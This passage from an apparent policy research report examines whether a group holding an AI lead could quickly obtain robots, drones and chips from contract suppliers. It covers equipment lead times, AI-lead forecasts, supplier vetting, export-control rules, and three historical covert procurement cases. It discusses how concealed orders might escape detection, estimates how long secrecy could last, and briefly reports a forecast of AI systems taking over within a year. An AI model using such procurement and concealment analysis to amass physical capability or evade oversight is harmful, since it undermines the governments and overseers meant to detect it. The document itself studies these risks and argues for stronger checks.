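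A new electronics plant takes about a year to reach volume production. In April 2025, Nvidia announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build AI supercomputers at new plants in Houston and Dallas, and it expected volume production within 12 to 15 months. Both manufacturers had built such plants many times before.

Chip plants (fabs) take much longer, especially in a new place. TSMC started its second Arizona fab in 2022. The building is complete, and crews are installing equipment for volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's transcript of the company's October earnings call. That is more than four and a half years. TSMC is faster at home in Tainan, where it has trained staff and nearby suppliers and can copy a process that already works. On the same call, it announced another 3-nanometre fab there and said it expects volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to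 20 months after the announcement.

New plants also have to wait for equipment, behind orders that other companies have already placed. Unimicron's chairman told a trade show that some key machines for making circuit boards now take 30 months to arrive, according to TechRadar. More than 80 percent of equipment takes longer to arrive than it used to, and over a fifth takes more than twice as long. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives lead times of up to eight months for the equipment used in TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC's finance chief acknowledged the equipment shortage but said the company had planned for it with suppliers well in advance.

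For chips, ordering is therefore far quicker than building a factory, which takes several years and is beyond almost every company. For robots, ordering saves less time and may save none. Suppose the group began building a robot assembly plant on the first day and had it running after 12 to 15 months. In the best case, a contract manufacturer would start assembly in month 6, so ordering would save six to nine months. But if the joint parts arrived only in month 16, the group's own plant would be ready before they did, and hiring a contract manufacturer would save no time.

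That comparison favors building, because a small group that has never run a factory might need much longer than Foxconn. Whether it rented or built, the group would depend on the same gearbox and board makers, and it would need to get grinding machines before it could build its own gearbox plant.

### How long an AI lead might last

Nobody has a good estimate of how long one company could stay clearly ahead. The closest forecasts are of how fast AI would improve once AI systems did all the research. Davidson gave a 40 percent chance that the first four months would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In a 2025 paper with Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, he put the chance of that much progress within a year at about 60 percent, and of ten years' progress within a year at about 20 percent.

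Forecasts of when this might begin have changed sharply. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was improving at about 65 percent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, this transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

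By November, the same forecasters expected advanced AI much sooner. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also applied a simple model of Davidson's to the new data, which gives superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can keep speeding up progress.

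Others disagree about the speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The piece also covers many sceptics. Forecasts that change this much within a year are a weak basis for a production schedule.

None of them gives the length of a lead, because that also depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose a rival is three months behind when AI research becomes automatic, and the leader then makes three years' progress in four months. During that burst, the rival is about 27 months behind, measured by the old pace of progress. But it still needs only three calendar months to reach the leader's current position, so it catches up once the leader slows down.

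If both companies follow the same path, the leader is clearly ahead for at most about the length of the burst plus the head start. That is seven months for a four-month burst and a three-month head start, or two years if each lasts a year. These inputs are assumptions, and the real lead could fall outside this range. More computing power, or AI used to hinder competitors, could extend the lead, and theft could end it early. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the system itself.

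A group that ordered its robots on the first day of a seven-month lead would receive almost nothing before the lead ended, even in the best case. With a two-year lead, it would receive all 10,000 robots after 10.5 months in the best case. If the joint parts delayed delivery to 20.5 months, it would still have a few months to use them. In the worst case, delivery would take 38.5 months, which is longer than either lead. Simple drones built from catalogue parts would arrive much sooner, because they need few precision joints and less tooling. A group could probably get some within a few months if it could find the boards.

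An open customer could instead order before the lead begins. An order placed in December 2026 would be complete in October 2027 in the best case, August 2028 if the joint parts took 14 months, and early 2030 in the worst case. But the customer would have to choose its hardware with the AI and engineers it already has, and pay for 10,000 robots before it knows whether it will ever have a lead.

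## How suppliers vet their customers

The fourth condition is acceptance. Even a group with enough time needs suppliers who will take its order. Suppliers check customers because they want to be paid and don't want to break the law. A well-known AI company that buys ordinary goods in its own country will usually satisfy them on both counts without saying much about what the goods are for.

### Whether the customer will pay

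A contract manufacturer spends money on a job long before the customer pays. It may buy components, reserve time on a production line and assign engineers. At Foxconn's net margin of 2.3 percent, an unpaid bill of $1 million cancels the profit on about $43 million of other sales. A supplier therefore checks a new customer's credit and asks for its financial accounts and often a deposit.

A contract manufacturer asks a customer for a demand forecast, usually covering the next year or so, because it has to order scarce parts and plan shifts. A large electronics manufacturing services (EMS) firm may turn down a solvent customer whose volume is too small to justify the engineering work. Reputation also counts, and an unknown firm has to show that it will still be in business when the moulds are ready.

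These commercial questions sometimes cover what the goods are for, since a forecast of 10,000 robots is believable only if the customer has a use for them. TSMC's visits to data-centre sites are a thorough check of this kind. But the supplier is checking whether the demand is real, and real demand can still be harmful. A company that truthfully says it wants robots for its warehouses, and can pay in advance, has answered everything a sales department is likely to ask.

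### What the law makes suppliers check

Legal vetting starts with checking the customer's name against government lists. American firms may not deal with people or companies on the Treasury's main sanctions list. The Commerce Department keeps a separate Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive some or all goods covered by American export rules. The government combines these and other lists in one searchable database, so a supplier can check a name in minutes.

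A customer's ownership is harder to check than its name. Treasury sanctions also cover companies in which listed persons own half or more. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, extended its own restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the change that November, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

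Export controls depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and sometimes how they will use it. Most ordinary goods can go to most countries without a licence. For a sensitive item, the exporter has to apply for one and name the final user and the intended use.

Export controls can cover drawings and software as well as physical objects. If an American company emails a controlled drawing to a machine shop in Taiwan, the email itself is an export and may need a licence. Showing the drawing to a foreign engineer in Ohio can also count as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. The bureau did not treat foreigners' use of a program on an American server as an export if they received no code,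 licence key or controlled technology.

A group that orders parts abroad can therefore face the legal check as early as when it sends drawings for a quotation. A drawing of an ordinary bracket can go to most countries without a licence, but a drawing of a military drone part usually needs one. The customer normally has to know the difference, because the shop sees only a shape and some dimensions.

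Weapons have stricter rules. American manufacturers of military equipment must register with the State Department even if they never export anything, and firearms makers need a separate federal licence. Germany requires a permit to produce weapons of war. An EMS firm couldn't lawfully treat an order for armed drones like an order for cameras. But these rules depend on what the product is, and a warehouse robot or a camera drone is not a weapon when it leaves the factory.

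### The foundry rule of January 2025

The most demanding customer checks in contract manufacturing apply to advanced chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to chips above certain performance limits. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that the foundry making a chip may not know how it will perform, and so may not know which restrictions apply. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that foundries struggled to detect customers who misstated their chips' performance. In the best-known case, chips that TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo ended up in Huawei processors.

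Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, reversed the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes. When a foundry or a packaging firm wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a restricted one designed or marketed for data centres. In its original form, the rule then required a licence for any destination in the world, unless the exporter could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

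1. The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging firm on an approved list does the packaging and attests to the same limit.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion. The limit applies to the total for all chips in the package, so two such chips would count as 40 billion.

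The bureau chose these crude measures because a foundry can check them without relying on the customer's honesty. A foundry always knows which process it is running, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm. The bureau's earlier guidance had treated a chip as suspicious if it went into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but the bureau then concluded that smaller chips could exceed the performance limits too. It also found that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse the file at all.

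#### Approved and authorized designers

The bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Boeing. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but Broadcom, OpenAI's partner in chip design, was.

A company that wants to join the list applies to the government. Officials from several agencies consider its record of "appropriate end-use activities", its compliance with export controls, its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources, and its relationships with other companies. They may also decide to visit. This comes much closer to investigating what a customer is doing than anything a sales department does. But the approval covers the company as a whole, so the company doesn't have to justify each later order. The government can suspend or revoke the status, and the company must promptly report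 any material change in what it told the officials.

Chip designers can be temporarily authorized without prior approval. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two American lists, which consist mostly of export-control partners. Neither the designer nor the headquarters of its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to the bureau.

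This status was due to become much narrower on 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would have kept it only by applying for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. Under the new date, designers who have not applied will lose the status within weeks.

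#### The form and the reports

The foundry must complete a vetting form for each authorized designer. According to the bureau, the questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it or any other party to the deal matches a name on the government's lists, and whether there are general warning signs. These signs include a freight company named as the final destination and a party that seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which it must investigate before going ahead.

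The question about overpaying could flag a group that pays extra to have its orders filled first, but it is probably a weak signal during a shortage, when many other buyers do the same.

The foundry then reports to the bureau every quarter. Each report contains the designer's name, address and contact person, the completed form, and the product names and quantities of chips sold that are restricted or presumed to be. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. Approved designers are exempt, so the government gets more regular information about companies it has not yet vetted than about the large companies on its approved list.

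The bureau puts the duty on foundries because the few firms that can make such chips can help check a much larger number of designers. The rule was hard to interpret, even for the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include companies with some of the best-staffed compliance departments in manufacturing. Its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) devotes one part to comments and questions on specific foundry provisions.

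### Whether foundries must still do these checks

For a year and a half, it was not entirely clear whether restricted chips needed a licence worldwide. The foundry rule added the presumption that a chip was restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in the same week. On 12 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (Wiley, 2025) describes the announcement and the guidance that followed a day later.

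The bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the rule in the regulations and did not make clear what would happen to the foundry checks. A foundry could therefore argue that the presumption no longer had consequences except for countries to which exports already required a licence.

In a letter to the bureau on 6 August, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), feared that foundries might read the non-enforcement of one rule as covering the other and ship unpackaged advanced chips to unapproved designers without checking them. He also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule all along. The main danger was therefore that they might stop following it, or use the ambiguity as a defence if the government later took them to court.

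Moolenaar proposed that the bureau could either publish a clarification or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging firms. The clarification would be like the bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026 on companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries. Lawyers regarded that guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

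The bureau postponed the foundry rule's April deadline, which suggested that it thought the rule was still in effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, keeps the checks in law. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, but keeps the presumption for foundries and packaging firms and makes it harder for some designers to overcome.

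The change affects chip designers in countries of concern, such as China and Russia, and in five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also affects designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in any of these countries. These designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or from an approved packaging firm, which leaves only the route through approved or authorized status. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that smaller chip designers without approved status had been the main users of the other two routes.

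It is less clear how much the presumption matters for everybody else. The bureau's summary of the new rule mentions no separate worldwide licence of the kind Moolenaar suggested. If a chip may go to Germany without a licence, presuming that it is a restricted chip changes little for a German designer with no foreign parent. The rule probably now mainly screens for restricted countries and companies owned from them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the bureau kept the worldwide reach of its controls over advanced chips that foreign plants make with American technology. A foundry in Taiwan is therefore not exempt from the rule just because it is not American.

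These checks pose little obstacle to an American AI company. The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports the deliveries. The rule was meant to keep chips away from China, and an American headquarters counts as reassurance that they won't end up there.

### Machine shops and on-demand platforms

Nothing comparable exists for metal parts. A machine shop typically receives a drawing, a quantity, a material and a delivery date. It may ask a new business customer for credit references or payment in advance. Shops that work for the defence and space industries also ask whether a drawing is export-controlled, because they have to limit who may see controlled drawings. A shop that makes pump housings for local factories may never have received one.

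Ordering from an on-demand platform takes even less conversation. The platform's software examines the shape of an uploaded part closely, but only to determine whether the platform can make it and what to charge.

The large American platforms generally make the customer responsible, in their terms, for saying whether a design is export-controlled. At Xometry, for example, a buyer can mark a part as controlled when requesting a quote, and the company then restricts the job to suitable American suppliers. Platforms also commonly refuse regulated firearm parts. Their terms include a general ban on unlawful use, but someone buying brackets doesn't have to describe the machine the brackets will go into.

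So the platforms rely on the customer's own statement about the design, which the bureau no longer accepts from chip designers. One reason is that the government considers any data-centre chip dangerous in the wrong hands, while most brackets are harmless no matter who has them. Another is that machined parts have no equivalent of a transistor count, a single number that the supplier can verify and that indicates something about what the product can do.

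Many of the large companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If a sequence matches, staff ask the customer about the work and can refuse the order. This screening is possible because biologists have catalogued many dangerous sequences. Nobody could compile a similar catalogue of dangerous gearboxes, because a warehouse robot and a military robot can use the same model.

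The table shows typical practice. Individual firms differ, and all of them have to obey sanctions and export law whatever they ask.

| Supplier | Checks on the customer | Checks on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip foundry | Ownership, headquarters, government lists, credit | Process, transistor count, packaging, destination |
| EMS firm | Accounts, credit, reputation, government lists | Forecast, volume, destination, whether the demand is real |
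| Machine shop | Credit references or advance payment | Whether it can make the part; export status if it does defence work |
| On-demand platform | Account, payment, delivery address | Whether it can make the part; customer declares export status |
| DNA synthesis company | Identity and institution | Match with dangerous sequences; purpose if there is a match |

### When suppliers do ask about purpose

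Most of these checks establish who the customer is and where the goods are going. That suggests a reputable company ordering lawful goods for delivery in its own country will seldom have to explain what it wants them for. A group could run into several exceptions.

Export law is the largest reason suppliers vet their customers. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised exporters of advanced chips to examine the end use as well as the end user, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley. It also suggested checking when the customer was founded and who owns it, and asking the end user for a signed certificate. The warning signs included an unknown delivery address and a data centre whose operator could not confirm that it had the infrastructure to run the chips. The main concern was that the chips might end up in China or another restricted country, which an American company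 buying them for an American data centre could have answered easily.

The November rule is unusual because it depends partly on how the chips will be used. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, because it regards them as less of a security threat. Regulators can therefore write rules about what a customer does with a product, although this one applies only to customers from particular countries.

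A foreign government may also ask an American buyer how it will use a product, even when the US government doesn't. In April 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's humanoid robot would not be used for military purposes. China had just begun requiring export licenses for the magnets. It wanted these assurances even though Tesla is a well-known company and was buying a component for a lawful product. A group that ordered robots would face such questions more often than one that ordered servers, because China makes nearly all humanoid robots and many of their parts.

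Lastly, an order for weapons involves government officials from the start. The group could avoid the rules on weapons orders only by ordering goods that really are civilian, so it would end up with civilian goods rather than weapons.

The general claim therefore holds best for domestic purchases of general-purpose goods, such as computers, milled parts, circuit boards and unarmed robots. An American company can buy 10,000 camera drones without a licence to own them. The aviation authority's rules on registering and flying drones apply to the operator and do not require the manufacturer to assess the buyer's plans.

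Acceptance is probably among the easier of the six conditions to meet for open ordering. Concealed ordering is harder, partly because the bureau has told exporters to look for features that a newly founded intermediary has. Difficulty also depends on the product. A foundry must check an unknown chip designer in detail, while a platform will sell brackets to almost anyone with a working payment card.

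### The case for wider checks

Governments could extend the foundry rule's approach to other goods. A manufacturer that received an unusually large order for robots, drones or their critical parts would have to ask what the order was for and report it to a government office. Dangerous programmes can use suppliers with no connection to weapons. Iraq's supergun project and A. Q. Khan's nuclear network, for example, both drew on ordinary engineering firms.

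The best argument for having suppliers send quarterly reports to one office is that the office could see the whole pattern of orders. A gearbox maker and a board maker each know only about their own order. Recording the buyer's stated purpose is also useful, even if the supplier can't verify it at the time. If a company says that 10,000 robots are for its warehouses, an official can later find out whether it has enough warehouses to use them. The Commerce Department already visits sites abroad to check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and domestic checks could use the same method.

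Large firms, at least, could check their customers at modest cost. If Xometry spent an hour a year on each of its roughly 68,000 buyers, at $50 an hour, it would spend $3.4 million, or about 0.6 percent of its 2024 revenue. Checking each order would cost much more, and many orders are worth only a few hundred dollars. Checking only orders above a set value would avoid most of that cost, and an hour's work is trivial on a $10 million contract.

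The thousands of small machine shops are a more serious problem. They could not all train someone to judge whether a customer's explanation made sense, and a regulator could not inspect them all. The foundry rule avoids this problem by putting the duty to vet customers on a few firms. For humanoid robots, the nearest equivalents to those firms would be the makers of precision gearboxes and roller screws. Many of these are in Japan and China, so an American rule would need their governments' help or would have to apply to importers. Simple drones need mostly catalogue parts, so they have no comparable small group of suppliers to regulate.

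Customers would also object, with some justification, that they need to protect trade secrets. A robot company may not want its supplier to know what its next product is for if that supplier also works for its competitors. The contracts that could stop foundries from analysing design files presumably exist for this reason. Companies could instead report directly to the government, as chip designers do when they apply for approved status. This would protect the secret from competitors, but the customer would have to trust the office that receives it.

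Vetting would also produce mostly false alarms if dangerous buyers are rare. Suppose one large buyer in 100,000 has a dangerous plan, and a check detects 90 percent of dangerous buyers but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. For every 100,000 buyers, it would flag about 1,000 innocent ones and probably the dangerous one. Officials could investigate a thousand companies, but they would soon learn to expect innocent explanations. A famous AI company would have a particularly believable explanation for its orders.

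The check would also fail if the plotter could tell the office to approve the order, as a head of state could. Davidson and colleagues include a head of state who misuses military procurement among their possible plotters. If leaders bought warehouse robots in good faith and later found another use for them, a useful check would have to come after delivery, when the robots leave the warehouses.

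## Three programmes that ordered from unwitting or willing suppliers

Buyers with something to hide have used other people's factories before. Huawei obtained chips it was not allowed to buy, Iraq ordered parts for a giant gun from British steel firms, and a small Malaysian factory machined parts for A. Q. Khan's nuclear network. In each case suppliers delivered goods for months or years, but none of the buyers got everything it wanted.

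### Sophgo's chips, 2023–2024

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, has been under a strict American export ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was under no such ban when it ordered chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, presenting them as its own products. The House Select Committee on China calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. It cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the number of chips at nearly 3 million. Both figures are outside estimates, and TSMC's annual report gives no quantity. $500 million is half a percent of TSMC's 2025 revenue, so the order would not necessarily have stood out.

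In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese authorities that month, and by 28 October it had stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying China with AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the foundry rule.

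TSMC itself may still have to pay a fine. American rules allow one of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, or about $1 billion on $500 million of wafers. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty in 2023 for shipping $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. That was about 27 cents per dollar of sales. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential", and added that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

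The arrangement worked for between 10 and 22 months, depending on when in 2023 the orders began. It ended because Huawei's processors were on the market, where TechInsights could obtain one. A group that kept its chips in its own data centre, or its robots in its own warehouse, would not face this risk.

Huawei also kept the chips it already had. A later teardown showed that its newer processor, the 910C, contains the same TSMC chip TechInsights found in 2024. Notebookcheck reported that 653,000 of these processors were expected to be made, each with two TSMC chips, for a total of about 1.3 million chips. Losing the supplier ended new production, but a buyer with a large enough stock could carry on for some time.

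TSMC tells investors that it has only limited knowledge of a chip's final use and may be unable to verify its performance. TSMC has an obvious legal interest in making that argument, but the US government accepted much of it in the foundry rule.

### Iraq's supergun, 1988–1990

Project Babylon was an Iraqi plan to build a gun far larger than any in existence, based on the designs of the artillery engineer Gerald Bull. Two British steel firms, Walter Somers and Sheffield Forgemasters, made sections of the barrel, which were ordered as tubes for a petrochemical plant.

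One firm, evidently Walter Somers, was suspicious almost at once and reported the approach from Bull's company in Belgium to defence intelligence, partly because Bull's company would not say who the customer was or what the tubes were for. According to a Security Service note of July 1988, quoted in The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996), a Ministry of Defence scientist listed gun barrels among the likely uses.

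Both firms also asked the trade department whether they needed export licences, Walter Somers in June and August 1988 and Forgemasters in July. They gave the department descriptions and drawings, according to a written answer in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. The department told them they needed no licence. It had involved the Ministry of Defence in the Walter Somers case but not in the Forgemasters case, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990).

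Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP who took up Walter Somers's case, told the Commons that he had offered officials a choice on the firm's behalf. The firm could withdraw from the contract, carry on, or complete the work so that the government could trace the goods. He said he repeated the offer a year later (Hansard, April 1990). The Herald reported that an internal briefing for Customs later supported his claim that the government had received warnings in 1988.

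Walter Somers seems to have done all a supplier could. It noticed something was wrong, told the authorities, handed over drawings and offered to help. The failure came afterwards, inside the government. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in 1996 that the trade department had made no contemporaneous record of what Miller and the firm's managing director said. As a result, the licensing officials could not connect the two firms' orders. If the defence ministry did think the tubes might be gun barrels, Scott wrote, failing to pass that on was "a serious omission". He accepted that muddle had played a part, but concluded that "it went further than mere muddle".

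Ministers then understated what officials had known. In December 1990 the trade secretary told Parliament that his department first learned of the military implications in April 1990. Scott found that, to answer accurately, the trade secretary would have had to admit that the department knew of "possible military implications" in June 1988. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) includes this finding.

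Accounts differ on how the project came to light. David James, who chaired Walter Somers's former parent company, told the inquiry that he noticed some odd tubes on a routine factory visit. The managing director assured him that the authorities had cleared them, but James rang MI6, the foreign intelligence service, anyway. He said he then learned through banking contacts that Forgemasters was making parts for a much bigger gun (Connett, 1993, *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'*). An early report in The Independent instead credits customs officers who were suspicious of the export papers.

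Both could be true. According to Hansard (1992), the government told the House of Lords that it had seen no clear connection between the gun and the British firms until late March 1990. Customs officers detained eight tubes at Teesport on 10 April. Other countries, including Turkey and Greece, also stopped shipments, and Greek police charged a British lorry driver with importing a gun. An unknown gunman had already shot Bull dead in Brussels in March.

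Most of the tubes had left Britain before anyone intervened. The opposition said 44 of the 52 had already been shipped, or about 85 percent, but the trade secretary said that nobody could build a complete full-sized gun from the parts Britain had supplied. Being able to stop the last delivery matters much more for a single large machine than for a stock of small ones, because most of a gun barrel is useless, while a buyer who gets 8,500 of 10,000 drones has most of what it ordered.

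Customs pushed to prosecute two men, even though lawyers gave the case less than a 50 percent chance of success (Connett). Prosecutors dropped the charges in November 1990.

### The Khan network's Malaysian supplier, 2001–2003

A. Q. Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory and also sold the technology abroad. Libya asked him for help in 1997. It wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that Khan would have had to buy or machine about a million parts for it. His associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, took some of this work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian firm with about 30 permanent staff, under a contract worth about $3.4 million.

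SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry and did not know where they would end up. The Malaysian police accepted this. Tahir had presented the job as oil and gas work, and the firm shipped only to Dubai. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who found it hard to confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge because many other machines use similar parts. A machinist with less training would probably not have recognised them either.

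The police had reasons to be lenient, however. The prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, and much of the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) argues that neither the firm nor the country broke any rules. But it also says that some of the network's suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, probably knew what the parts could be for, while others knew nothing.

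SCOPE is also a poor example of avoiding construction. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that, according to police, the firm built its factory to fill this order. A consultant recommended by Tahir imported and set up machines and supervised the work. One of the network's middlemen had allegedly recommended machinery in a note dated March 2001, and the first of four consignments left 21 months later, in December 2002. Even then, SCOPE lacked the know-how for the most demanding parts. Ordering also spared Libya only some of the building, because the network was equipping a workshop there for components it could not get elsewhere. One middleman allegedly failed to obtain supplies for that workshop even after Libya had paid.

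On 4 October 2003 the authorities in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers from the ship *BBC China*. The CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory and tracked the shipment from Malaysia, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. The Malaysian police heard about the case only in November, when CIA and MI6 officers came to see them.

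RUSI identifies the seized cargo as the factory's fourth shipment, so the first three presumably at least reached Dubai. Tahir told the police that another supplier's goods on the same ship went on to Libya untouched, and that another consignment arrived after the seizure. The network lost Libya as a customer that December, when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Malaysia cleared SCOPE and detained Tahir under a law that allowed it to hold him indefinitely without trial, as Dawn reported.

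Tahir and the consultant could see that the workers suspected nothing and the local police weren't asking questions, but they were unaware that the CIA was watching. A buyer who hears no objections may conclude that its secret is safe when an intelligence agency is waiting for a better moment to act.

### How the six conditions fared

None of these buyers had an AI lead, so in the table a programme meets the time condition if useful goods arrived before somebody stopped the supply.

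| Condition | Sophgo and Huawei | Iraq's supergun | Khan's Malaysian supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeability | Held | Held for the tubes | Held after the firm built a factory; failed for the hardest parts |
| Capacity | Held | Held | Held, because the factory was new |
| Time | Held for perhaps 3 million chips | Failed; the gun was incomplete | Failed; the plant was incomplete |
| Acceptance | Held until October 2024 | Held until April 1990, despite suspicions | Held for all four shipments |
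| Secrecy | Held until October 2024 | Broke down in stages from June 1988 | Failed by August 2003 at the latest |
| Control | Huawei kept its stock but lost new supply | Failed at the last delivery | Failed at the fourth shipment |

The programmes had the least trouble getting suppliers to accept their orders. All the suppliers took the work, including one that distrusted the customer from the start. How much a supplier risks by taking such work is unclear. By August 2026, none of the four manufacturers was known to have paid a penalty over these orders, although TSMC still might.

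Exposure was slow. Britain stopped the gun 22 months after Walter Somers's first inquiry about a licence. The seizure at Taranto came ten months after SCOPE's first shipment and 31 months after the note about machinery. By comparison, the 10,000-robot order described earlier would take 10.5 months at best, and 20.5 months if the joint parts were late.

Suppose that exposure is equally likely in every month and takes 20 months on average. The chance that an order stays secret for *t* months is then e^(−t/20), which is 59 percent for 10.5 months and 36 percent for 20.5. Three cases are far too few to support the 20-month figure, so these percentages show only how much a faster delivery would help. A quick programme could plausibly finish before investigators as slow as those in the three cases discovered it.

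### The cases nobody hears about

All three programmes are famous because somebody exposed them. A buyer who ordered and used what it needed without being found out would not appear in any history. The three known failures could therefore be three in four attempts or three in 300, and we cannot tell from these cases alone which is closer.

This also affects the estimate of how long secrecy lasts. An average taken only from exposed programmes leaves out the months that undiscovered programmes stayed secret, so it makes exposure look faster than it is. If many undiscovered programmes exist, the 59 percent above is too low.

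But the record leaves out early failures too. When a supplier refuses a strange order in the first phone call, there is usually no investigation or newspaper story. Walter Somers was also asked about aiming equipment for the same gun, and the trade department told the company it would not get a licence. That refusal is on record only because the rest of the project later became a scandal. Counting such cases would make ordering look harder, so it isn't obvious whether the known cases make it seem easier or harder than it is.

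Wars and defectors occasionally reveal orders that succeeded. The American Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. The department released the list of licences only in March 1991, just after the Gulf War. Much of the equipment that American aircraft bombed at Iraq's strategic sites in that war was American-made. Iraq did not have to hide these purchases from Washington, which had approved them. They are therefore better evidence about whether suppliers and authorities will accept orders than about whether a buyer can keep them secret, and they suggest that a buyer the authorities favour can obtain a great deal.

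Many orders succeeded even in the programmes that failed. Most of Iraq's tubes left Britain, three of SCOPE's four consignments apparently got through, and Huawei received millions of chips. A single order usually worked, but these programmes failed because they depended on repeated orders or on receiving every part.

### How far the cases apply to an AI company

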